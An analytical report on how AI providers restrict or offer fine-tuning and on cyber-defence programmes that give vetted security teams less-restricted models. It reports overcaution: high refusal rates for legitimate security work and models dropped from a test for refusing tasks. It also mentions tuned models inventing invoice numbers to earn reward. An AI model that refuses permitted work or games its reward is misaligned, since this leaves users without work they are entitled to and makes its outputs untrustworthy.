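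The method works much like OpenAI's RFT. Each answer gets a reward between −1 and 1 under the customer's scoring rules, and training updates a LoRA adapter. The customer can have the model reason minimally or at length during training. Google suggests using the method with as few as several dozen prompts, but recommends hundreds of examples for SFT.

Google lets customers combine up to 16 scoring rules, each with its own weight. A rule can compare the answer with a stored one, ask another Gemini model to judge it, run a piece of Python code, or send it to the customer's own program for checking. The insurer might use three:

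reward = 0.5 × pile + 0.25 × reason + 0.25 × invoice

The first rule checks whether the claim went to the right pile, and the second asks a Gemini model to judge the explanation. The third sends the answer to the insurer's software, which looks up the invoice number and returns 1 if it is real and −1 if it is invented. An answer with the right pile, a good explanation and a real invoice number scores 1. The same answer with an invented number scores 0.5.

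The third rule discourages the invented invoice numbers described earlier, but it protects only against cheats the insurer has thought of. In September, Google added a web page for setting up these jobs, where customers can try their scoring rules on sample prompts before paying for training. These trials might reveal some of the cheats the insurer missed.

Google also lets customers follow SFT with reinforcement tuning, which OpenAI didn't allow for o4-mini. The insurer could teach Gemini 3.5 Flash its house style using well-written letters, then use scoring rules to make the decisions in the model's letters more accurate.

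Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for requests to tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Tuning therefore saves money only if it shortens requests by more than a third. If the insurer needed 3,000 tokens of instructions, examples and claim text to get good results from the standard model, but only 1,000 with a tuned one, tuning would halve its input costs. If prompts stayed the same length, the insurer would pay 50% more, which would be worthwhile only if the answers improved enough.

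### The Gemini models left out

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. By 23 November, Google Cloud had not announced fine-tuning for any of these models or for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had not announced a ban either, and the reason for the lack of an announcement may differ by model.

The simplest explanation for why Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't be tuned is its release stage. Google made each of the four tunable Gemini 3 models generally available before offering tuning for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview at the end of November, months after customers had begun asking to fine-tune it. Google may have seen little point in building tuning for a model that it never finished. This doesn't explain why Google didn't finish the model. Whatever the reason, customers who wanted a successor to their tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro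 didn't get one.

The Gemini 4 models were too new for their absence to prove much. Neon had been out for five days and Argon for 41, about half as long as Google took to offer tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google sells Carbon and Neon as "Frontier Models" under additional terms, and offers its permissive variants for cyber defence only to approved customers. It might also decide that customers shouldn't change the weights of such models, but it hasn't said so.

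Google built Hydrogen for speed and efficiency, and expects customers to move to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google opens tuning for Hydrogen within a few months but not for Carbon or Argon, that would suggest a policy of keeping customers from fine-tuning its most capable models. If it opens tuning for none of the three, cost or lack of demand would be the more likely reason.

Capability can't explain every gap in tuning access. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and announced no tuning for either, but it opened the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning in November. Google is unlikely to have withheld tuning from two models because they were too capable and then offered it for their successor. More likely, it was releasing Flash models faster than it could add tuning, and chose to add it only to the latest.

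### Microsoft's extension for GPT-4o

Microsoft used fine-tuning of older OpenAI models to attract customers. On 26 February 2026, it announced that current customers could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini after it retired the standard versions (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Other firms had until 31 March to become fine-tuning customers of these models, and Microsoft encouraged them to bring their training data and the code they had written for OpenAI's service.

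Microsoft promised existing customers that they could train new versions until at least the end of September 2026 (its table says 31 September, which doesn't exist) and use them until 31 March 2027. A firm that joined on the last day could therefore train for at least six months, and a model trained at the end of September could be used for six months. Microsoft didn't state a minimum amount of training, so a firm may have been able to keep this option cheaply by running one small job before the deadline.

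The announcement suggests that Microsoft offered the extension to keep heavy users. Microsoft said that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. Even two trillion tokens spread across 1,000 customers would average two billion each. These customers pay for every token, and forcing them to retrain on a newer model would give them a reason to consider other suppliers.

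Microsoft also claimed that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This seems to have been wrong, at least for GPT-4o, which OpenAI still listed for fine-tuning in August 2026. But by then OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and to those who had stopped using their tuned models. For those firms, Microsoft was in practice the only option, provided they had signed up with it before the end of March.

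In February, Microsoft planned to stop all training of GPT-4.1 when it retired the standard model, but by June it had extended training for this model too, letting existing customers continue for about six months longer. Fine-tuned versions will run on Azure for nine months after OpenAI shuts down the ones it hosts. To get those nine months, a firm that trained its model with OpenAI would have to train it again with Microsoft, which would be possible if Microsoft still counted the firm as an existing customer.

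## Who is admitted to selective programmes, and what do they get?

In OpenAI's Custom Models programme, which began in November 2023, the company's researchers trained models for large customers on those customers' data. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran programmes that gave approved cyber-security teams a model that refused less of their work, but did not let them train it. Applications for GPT-4 fine-tuning and for the reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) research programme mostly concerned the applicant's task. For the cyber-security programmes, the companies also checked who the applicant was and how well it protected its accounts.

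### Custom Models

By April 2024, OpenAI had met dozens of customers to discuss Custom Models and had formally added a service called assisted fine-tuning. In this service, OpenAI's technical staff work with the customer's and use extra training settings and larger-scale versions of methods like LoRA. OpenAI recommended it for organisations that need help preparing training data, building tests or choosing a training method.

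Its example was the SK Telecom project described earlier. SK Telecom has more than 30 million subscribers, and a company that size can justify several weeks of engineering work for a modest improvement in each call.

Fully custom-trained models are for customers with millions of examples or billions of tokens of their own data. OpenAI built one on case law for Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and had already tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material, adjusted the later stages of training and used feedback from lawyers. OpenAI calls this kind of work training "from scratch", but the earliest stage it mentions is mid-training, which normally starts from a partly trained model.

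OpenAI reported that Harvey's custom model gave 83% more factual responses and that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Because the comparison was with GPT-4, these figures don't show how much Harvey gained over the cheaper methods it had tried first.

OpenAI set no formal entry requirements and gave no price in its April announcement. At the $90 per million tokens it charged for experimental GPT-4 fine-tuning, one pass through 10 billion tokens would cost $900,000. This estimate is rough because Harvey's model was trained differently and also took up researchers' time. The insurer from the earlier examples wouldn't come close to qualifying. With 50,000 old claims of 1,000 tokens each, it would have 1/200 as much data as Harvey.

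It's unclear whether OpenAI still accepts new customers for Custom Models. In May 2026, it added a note to the April 2024 announcement saying that its fine-tuning platform had closed to new users. The note doesn't mention Custom Models, and the closing dates in OpenAI's list of retirements apply to "self-serve" fine-tuning, so the closure doesn't formally end the programme.

### Why security teams want a less restricted model

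Suppose the insurer's security team finds a flaw in the website where customers file claims. To judge how urgent the flaw is, the team wants to write a working attack and run it against a test copy of the site. A criminal might ask an AI model for the same code. Security specialists call such work dual-use, and a model that can't distinguish the two users may refuse both.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from the leading models. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google, in its own testing, excluded Anthropic's models after Claude Opus 4.6 from one comparison because they refused to do the tasks.

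Providers usually run filters (classifiers) around a model to block requests or answers that look dangerous. The model may also refuse requests itself because of its safety training. A provider can switch off a filter for one customer without changing the model's weights, but it has to train the model further, or train another version, to change what the model itself refuses.

Suppose the team sends 100 legitimate requests. The filter blocks 30, and the model refuses 10 of the other 70, so the team gets 60 answers. If the provider removes the filter and the model keeps refusing one request in seven, the team gets about 86. The number might be lower, because the filter was probably blocking the riskiest requests, which the model is more likely to refuse. The provider would have to change the model's weights to get the rest answered.

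### OpenAI's Daybreak

In April 2026, OpenAI extended its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be "cyber-permissive". According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI fine-tuned it to add hacking skills and make it refuse less often, and offered it only to users in the highest tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

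In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into a two-tier one called Daybreak. In the Daybreak Blue tier, it removed the system-level cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The model's weights evidently stayed the same, because it could still refuse some highly dual-use requests in Blue, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

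Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to improve skills such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and chaining attacks, and to reduce refusals of riskier requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page lists fine-tuning as "Not supported", so customers can't train the model further themselves.

Versions with fewer refusals are harder to get for the most capable models. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered Blue users fewer refusals in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. To get the same for GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user also had to belong to an organisation with Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, required a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI doesn't explain in its guide whether it reduces refusals in the GPT-6 models by changing filters, weights or both.

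Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models' hacking ability, among other risks, and "Critical" is a higher level than "High". GPT-5.6-Cyber reached High. Astra reached Critical during safety testing, and OpenAI delayed its release. A few months later, OpenAI still let approved Red organisations use Astra with reduced refusals, although the higher rating may have made the company stricter about who could use it.

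### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme began with a single level of access. Its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, offered a "safeguards adjustment" to customers whose legitimate security work kept getting blocked. The programme was free, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, and covered Claude's Opus and Sonnet models.

In October 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers. Defense Access covers work like analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems (red teaming), including writing the attack code. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. All three include recent models from the Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet families.

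Anthropic appears to change only the filters for approved customers. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* guide, it promises "reduced blocking classifiers" and doesn't mention a specially trained model. Under Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an administrator applies the approval to a particular workspace, so one company can have both restricted and less restricted access, which also fits this explanation. Anthropic warns approved customers that they may still see refusals from the model and blocks from its classifiers.

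Other safeguards stay in place. For instance, a team with Specialized Access still has the normal restrictions on biology. Anthropic also prohibits some cyber activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

### Google's Fairwind Program

In July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its first model of this kind that year. Its weights differ from those of Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google fine-tuned it to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. Google planned to offer it to governments and trusted partners through CodeMender, its code-security agent.

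The fine-tuning seems to have helped. Given the same number of attempts on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the cyber model found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with standard Flash is the most useful because the two models share a base. Google ran the test on its own software, so outside teams might see a larger or smaller gain.

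Google launched the Fairwind Program in September with a successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. It then added cyber variants of three Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon and Neon. It released the Argon and Carbon variants on the same days as the standard models, and the Neon variant followed five days after its standard model. All three variants are generally available, but only to customers on the Fairwind allowlist.

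Google Cloud labels the Gemini 4 variants "cyber-permissive" but doesn't say how Google made them. Google may have fine-tuned them, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, or only reduced the filtering. Their separate names don't prove that they have separate weights. For example, OpenAI uses a separate model name for Daybreak Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol on Amazon Bedrock, although the difference it describes is in the filters.

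| Programme | What the provider changed | Did the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol | removed system-level cyber filters | no |
| Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber | trained for more skill and fewer refusals | yes |
| Cyber Verification Program | reduced blocking by filters | apparently not |
| Fairwind, Gemini 4 variants | made the models more permissive | not stated |

### What applicants have to show

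Anthropic is the most specific about the evidence applicants must provide. To apply for Defense Access, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide in two days.

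The insurer's security team could probably meet those conditions. If it also had staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, they would need Red Team Access, which requires much more evidence:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or the cyber-security section of the annual report
- the team's name, leader and approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand
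- staff certifications, public research or a redacted test report

The insurer must also confirm that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and limits outgoing network connections. Anthropic allows up to 75 users in this tier, including every administrator of the organisation. It aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand has slowed reviews. If the team qualified only for Defense Access, it would get that while Anthropic reviewed the rest of its application.

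A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability can qualify by a separate route. It must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, have public information about its services, and show evidence of work for a client in the past 12 months.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government and doesn't decide alone. It limits the tier to 25 users and sets no target date. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Existing members of Project Glasswing, an earlier programme, move into this tier without new approval for current models.

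Good paperwork doesn't guarantee admission, because Anthropic also considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. A firm can do little about where it operates, though it can train its staff to get certified. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

OpenAI's criteria leave more room for judgement. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably makes the insurer a weaker candidate than a company that protects widely used software. OpenAI says that buying its products or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access.

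Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. According to OpenAI, individuals who already had access had to meet the new account-security requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep it.

Google's process is the least open of the three. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google gives priority to governments, makers of widely used technology and operators of critical services, including financial networks, so the insurer might be able to argue for priority. Customers seeking early access to Gemini fine-tuning also had to go through sales staff.

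### What customers can do with the access, and how they can lose it

A company that fine-tunes a model can usually build it into a product, as the customers with tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models did. The cyber programmes are much stricter. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in anything customer-facing and directs companies that want to use it that way to a separate partner programme. Google limits its cyber models to partners' internal security teams, requires partners to track employees' use and forbids them to share or resell access.

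Anthropic allows some outside work but approves each service separately. For example, a security firm's staff can use Claude to examine a client's systems if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. By December 2026, firms could also apply to build certain defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic wasn't yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts.

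Customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption. This monitoring has largely kept the programme off Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic requires. Reduced cyber filtering is therefore hardest to get on Bedrock, the only cloud that sells Claude fine-tuning.

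Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation for serving outside customers without approval. If an organisation adds too many users to one of the two higher tiers in Claude Console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Providers can also withdraw their own variants at short notice. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027, 88 days later. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. It suggests that customers switch to the most capable cyber model they already have permission to use.

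Losing such a model sets a customer back less than losing a fine-tuned one, because the customer never invested in training it. The insurer's security team could go back to a standard model and put up with more refusals.

### Did provider-made variants replace customer fine-tuning?

OpenAI announced on 14 April 2026 that it was fine-tuning its own models for defenders, and 23 days later, on 7 May, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations. The timing could mean that OpenAI decided to do the training itself and offer customers only the results.

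OpenAI hasn't drawn that connection in its notices about the closure. In its list of retirements, it presents the end of self-serve fine-tuning and of GPT-5.5-Cyber as separate matters. For customers losing GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a standard model. The trusted-access programme also existed before April, so OpenAI didn't create it to make up for the closure.

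The products also meet different needs. The insurer fine-tunes a model to teach it how the insurer's staff sort claims, and no cyber variant contains that information. A security team may also want its model to learn from private data, such as reports of past attacks on its company, but the cyber programmes don't offer that. They give every approved customer the same variant or the same reduction in filtering.

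Ordinary fine-tuning was also an unreliable way to get a more permissive model for security work. If a customer trained a model to write attack code on request, the model would risk failing OpenAI's test for help with illicit acts, even if the customer meant to use the code only on its own systems. The cyber variants therefore mostly met a need that self-serve fine-tuning had never officially covered.

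Google's record is the strongest evidence against a general policy of replacing customer fine-tuning with specialised versions, because Google has offered both for the same base model. When it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, customers could already fine-tune the standard Gemini 3.5 Flash in a public preview. It released a cyber version of Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and opened the standard model to customer fine-tuning in November.

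At Anthropic there was little to replace, because Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune.

There may still be an indirect link. A provider can test one permissive variant thoroughly and give it to hundreds of approved organisations, whereas each customer's fine-tuned model needs its own safety check. This is a good reason to prefer provider-made variants for dangerous skills like writing attack code, but a much weaker reason to stop an insurer from training a model to sort claims.

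## Why is OpenAI closing self-serve fine-tuning?

OpenAI told customers in May 2026 that its newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need fine-tuning. That is probably true for many customers, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had added no new base models to the service for a year, and Google was opening newer models to tuning in the same months. OpenAI may also have wanted to free up computing capacity and staff, though the evidence is indirect. It hasn't given safety as a reason.

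### Three closing dates

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 (scheduled) | everyone else |

Under the July rule, whether a customer can train new models depends on how recently it used a fine-tuned model. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples had a fine-tuned model for winter storm claims and last used it in April. In July it would have lost the right to train a new version for the next winter. OpenAI didn't say whether using the old model again would restore that right.

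It is unclear whether customers can still start training jobs on 6 January. OpenAI's email to customers, as a recipient quoted it in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, has training continuing "through" 6 January, but its documentation lists that date as the day it stops accepting jobs. A careful customer would start its last job by 5 January.

### How long will existing models run?

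OpenAI promised that fine-tuned models would keep running until their base models were "deprecated". The word is confusing because in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a model becomes deprecated when the company announces its retirement, months before shutting it down. Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI switch off a customer's model on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI hasn't closed self-serve fine-tuning. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that fine-tuned models were still running in early October on base models that OpenAI had deprecated in April. A user in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* sensibly inferred that a tuned model stops when its base model shuts down.

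| Base model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

The first shutdown also covered fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the October models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having closed on time.

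Suppose the insurer was using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 when OpenAI announced the closure in May. GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet. One user in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' notice of a shutdown, OpenAI's normal minimum for such models. The insurer could reasonably have planned to retrain its model in early January and use it for some months while looking for a replacement.

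That plan failed on 14 October, when OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.1. The insurer can still retrain until early January, but a version trained then would run for little more than a week. Six months' notice would have let it run until mid-April.

Other customers are in the same position, because by 14 January OpenAI is due to have shut down every base model it opened to self-serve fine-tuning. Unless OpenAI makes an exception, its promise to keep existing fine-tuned models running therefore gives customers only eight more days after training ends.

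One possible exception is dedicated capacity, which OpenAI's sales team may offer to some developers. OpenAI doesn't publish a price or say whether fine-tuned versions qualify. Dedicated capacity would probably make little sense for an insurer whose tuned model costs tens of dollars a month to run. If Microsoft still accepts such customers, the insurer might do better to retrain on Microsoft's cloud, where tuned versions will run for longer.

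When OpenAI announced in November 2023 that it would retire the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it told customers that their fine-tuned versions were not affected. OpenAI shut down that base model in September 2024. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 don't have the same protection.

Customers using GPT-4.1 nano could easily misjudge how much time they had left. According to a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, customers could still fine-tune the model three months before its shutdown. In June, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement, but it has since scheduled that model to shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who followed the advice in October would have to move again within about five months.

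### The reason OpenAI gave

In its email to developers, OpenAI explained the closure by saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting was now cheaper and faster, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers (2026) reports this explanation in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article for the software company Tessl. The forum user who quoted the email reproduced only the timetable, and OpenAI's public notices about the closure give the dates but no reason.

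The claim about instructions is plausible. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the model interprets prompts literally and thoroughly. If the insurer fine-tuned an older model only to make it answer with one of three labels, a newer model could probably do that from a short prompt.

But a model that follows instructions well only helps a customer who can write them. The insurer's staff may agree on which claims look suspicious but be unable to list all the signs, and their past decisions contain information that a short prompt would miss. One customer in the *What will happen* thread used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because prompting and retrieval hadn't produced a consistent personality. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 is concise and direct by default, and that conversational products may need explicit guidance on personality and warmth.

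Newer models may also improve unevenly. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the large AI companies make their models less general by training them for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). A customer whose task falls outside those uses would have more reason to fine-tune. The paper is commentary, and it offers an anecdote about one programmer's difficulties rather than a test.

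### Is prompting cheaper?

It depends on how much text the prompt needs. *GPT 5.5 capabilities and reactions* lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The table compares GPT-5.5 with a fine-tuned GPT-4o, at its August 2024 prices, for the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims of 1,000 tokens each.

| Option | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | $39 |
| GPT-5.5, claim text only | $53 |
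| GPT-5.5, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples per claim | $153 |

These figures exclude the cost of any reasoning that GPT-5.5 writes and any discount for repeating the same instructions. Three training passes through 2,000 old claims would cost about $150 with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning would pay for itself in under two months if the insurer needed the longer prompt, or in almost 11 months if it could send the claim text alone.

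OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens, so its real costs fell even though its listed price rose. The insurer would save little from this, because nearly all its tokens are in the insurance claims it sends to the model. A smaller new model might well be cheaper than a tuned GPT-4o, but OpenAI's statement about following instructions was about GPT-5.5, so the insurer would have to check that the smaller model was good enough.

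Fine-tuning also requires staff to collect training examples, check them, test the tuned model and repeat the work when OpenAI retires the base model. A few days of that work would cost far more than $150. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for vendors and users compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Prompting is certainly quicker to set up, and counting staff time, OpenAI is probably right that it is also cheaper for most small customers.

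### Did demand really fall?

OpenAI hasn't published figures on how many customers were still fine-tuning. In 2025 it was still promoting fine-tuning, and in a report for businesses it compared a standard model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned model to a tailored one. Microsoft kept training open for customers with tuned GPT-4o models, who number in the hundreds according to davevoutila.

OpenAI may also have partly caused any fall in demand for fine-tuning. By May 2026, a customer could compare GPT-5.5 with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but not with a fine-tuned GPT-5.5. If the standard GPT-5.5 did better, the customer would stop fine-tuning, and OpenAI would count one fewer use that required it. But the customer might have preferred a fine-tuned GPT-5.5 to both, so the comparison wouldn't show that fine-tuning had stopped being useful.

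Outside OpenAI, demand for fine-tuning seems to have split. Latent.Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) guesses that about 80% of AI engineers were giving up fine-tuning anyway, but says Cursor and Cognition, which make programming assistants, had increased their reinforcement fine-tuning of open models. Laurie Voss of Arize, also quoted by Sawers, describes a small group of companies that train more than ever while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize and Tessl sell products for the second approach, so they benefit if it succeeds.

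Companies that sell fine-tuning of open models say the opposite. In July, Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reported that the cloud company Crusoe had launched such a service and called fine-tuning "a standard part" of building with open models. Crusoe's customers can download the tuned weights, so they could keep using their models after a shutdown like OpenAI's. Fireworks AI (2026), another seller, responded to OpenAI's closure by comparing customers of closed platforms to tenants whose landlord can give notice at any time. Both companies were advertising, but Crusoe at least expected enough demand to build a product.

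Google is a better comparison because it also sells closed models that were improving. Between June and November, it opened four Gemini 3 models to customer tuning. It would have had little reason to do so if better models had made fine-tuning unnecessary.

This is evidence against the claim that nobody needs fine-tuning any more, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim that fewer uses require it. Google may be serving a smaller group of customers who had already built products on tuned Gemini 2.5 models. The four models are also from Google's smaller, cheaper lines, and a company could sell tuning for its small models while believing that its best model rarely needs it.

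But OpenAI also sells small models, and it stopped offering tuning for new ones. It tells customers losing a tuned GPT-4.1 to move to GPT-6 Luna, which it also recommends as the successor to GPT-5 nano. Customers often fine-tune small models to avoid paying for a large one, and they still have that reason when large models improve. The two companies therefore probably disagreed about how much the service was worth to them, which depends on its costs as well as on customers' needs.

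### A service with ageing models

OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations exactly a year after it made GPT-4.1 nano available for supervised fine-tuning, the last model it added for that method. Fifteen days before the closure, it announced that it would shut down o4-mini, the only model customers could use for reinforcement fine-tuning. One user in the *winding down* thread called this the first sign that fine-tuning was "doomed", and another complained that the choice of models had already been too limited.

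This explains the timing well, since without new base models the service had to end when the old ones did, and the final dates for training and for GPT-4.1 are only eight days apart. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped adding models. In August 2024, OpenAI had promised to keep investing in customisation, and GPT-5 could technically support reinforcement fine-tuning, since Microsoft offered it to invited customers.

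OpenAI said in an April email, which a user copied into the *Deprecation notice* thread, that it was retiring the older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". Fine-tuning makes models harder to retire, because to retire one completely OpenAI also has to take away its customers' tuned versions. Every new model it opened to tuning would create the same problem later.

### Hosting costs and scarce capacity

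If 1,000 customers each send a few requests a day to tuned versions of an old model, OpenAI must keep that model running, with enough servers for all of them, even after most other customers have stopped using it. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI listed no hourly hosting fee in its 2024 announcement, so a tuned model that nobody used would have earned it nothing.

The July rule would fit a concern about idle tuned models, because it stopped customers who weren't using theirs from making more. But OpenAI left the existing idle models in place, which limited the savings. OpenAI hasn't published its hosting costs, and a customer in the *self-serve* thread was only guessing that the closure might be "a way to save money".

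Outsiders more often attribute the closure to scarce computing capacity. A forum user guessed that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until its planned Stargate data centres provided spare capacity. Latent.Space also said the closure would make sense if computing power was extremely short, and grouped it with the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, as part of a wider cut in "side quests".

OpenAI's reasons for closing Sora are better documented. Malay Mail's *End of side quest* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff in March not to let "side quests" distract them from AI agents. TheWrap's *Disney Ends $1 Billion OpenAI Partnership After Sora Shuts Down* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI closed Sora to move computing resources and top staff to productivity tools. OpenAI announced Sora's closure about six weeks before it began closing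 fine-tuning. The reports don't mention fine-tuning, so they show only that OpenAI was cutting products at the time to focus on agents and productivity tools.

Closing fine-tuning might not save much computing power. If the insurer replaced a tuned GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.5 and a long prompt, each claim would probably take more computation. OpenAI would earn more from each claim, though, and could serve the insurer on the same model as everyone else. Saving staff time may have mattered more, because engineers must adapt a fine-tuning service to each new model and maintain its safety tests, however few customers use it.

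### Was safety a reason?

In November 2023, OpenAI cited safety when restricting GPT-4 fine-tuning, saying it would admit more developers as quality and safety improved. It didn't repeat that reason in its 2026 public notices about the closure or in the parts of the email that Sawers quotes. Its list of retirements mentions launching "safer and more capable models", but as a general explanation for replacing old models.

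An urgent safety problem is also an unlikely reason, because OpenAI turned away new organisations first and gave active customers eight more months to train models. If it had found that fine-tuned models were dangerous, it would have had reason to stop active customers too.

OpenAI gave less than six months' notice for GPT-4.1, compared with the full six months for GPT-5. Its policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, so one of these could be the reason. But OpenAI also gave only about three months' notice for some of its text-to-speech models that same October, and it didn't cite safety or compliance in either case.

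Safety could still have influenced the earlier decision not to let customers fine-tune newer models. Those models are more capable, so a customer who weakened their refusals might do more harm, and OpenAI would have needed to test every tuned version. OpenAI hasn't said whether this affected its decision. Even if the company thought the risk was manageable, the cost of testing would have been a reason not to offer fine-tuning for these models.

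## What do the restrictions protect, and what do they cost?

Restricting the fine-tuning of frontier models probably gives defenders a few extra months in fields like hacking, where the best closed models are well ahead of anything an attacker could train elsewhere. For most other uses it protects little, because anyone can fine-tune open-weight models, and the best of these are about four months behind the best closed ones. Much of the harm falls on outside researchers, who can't repeat important safety experiments on OpenAI's newer models. Some customers also lose specialised behaviour that they can't easily get another way.

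The providers have said little about why they leave particular models out, so outsiders have to reconstruct the safety argument. As a defence against misuse, it works only if three things are true:

- The restricted model is meaningfully more capable than models people can fine-tune elsewhere.
- The harm requires changed weights, and prompting alone wouldn't be enough.
- The provider's selection keeps out customers who would cause harm, whether through malice or carelessness.

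### How far ahead are the restricted models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model an overall capability score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier estimate, it put the gap at three months and 7 points, so open models don't seem to have gained ground overall.

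The table combines some of Epoch's scores with the access rules described in earlier sections.

| Model | Score | Who could fine-tune it in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | existing OpenAI customers, Microsoft customers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.7 | Google Cloud customers |
| o4-mini | 146.9 | existing OpenAI customers, Microsoft customers |
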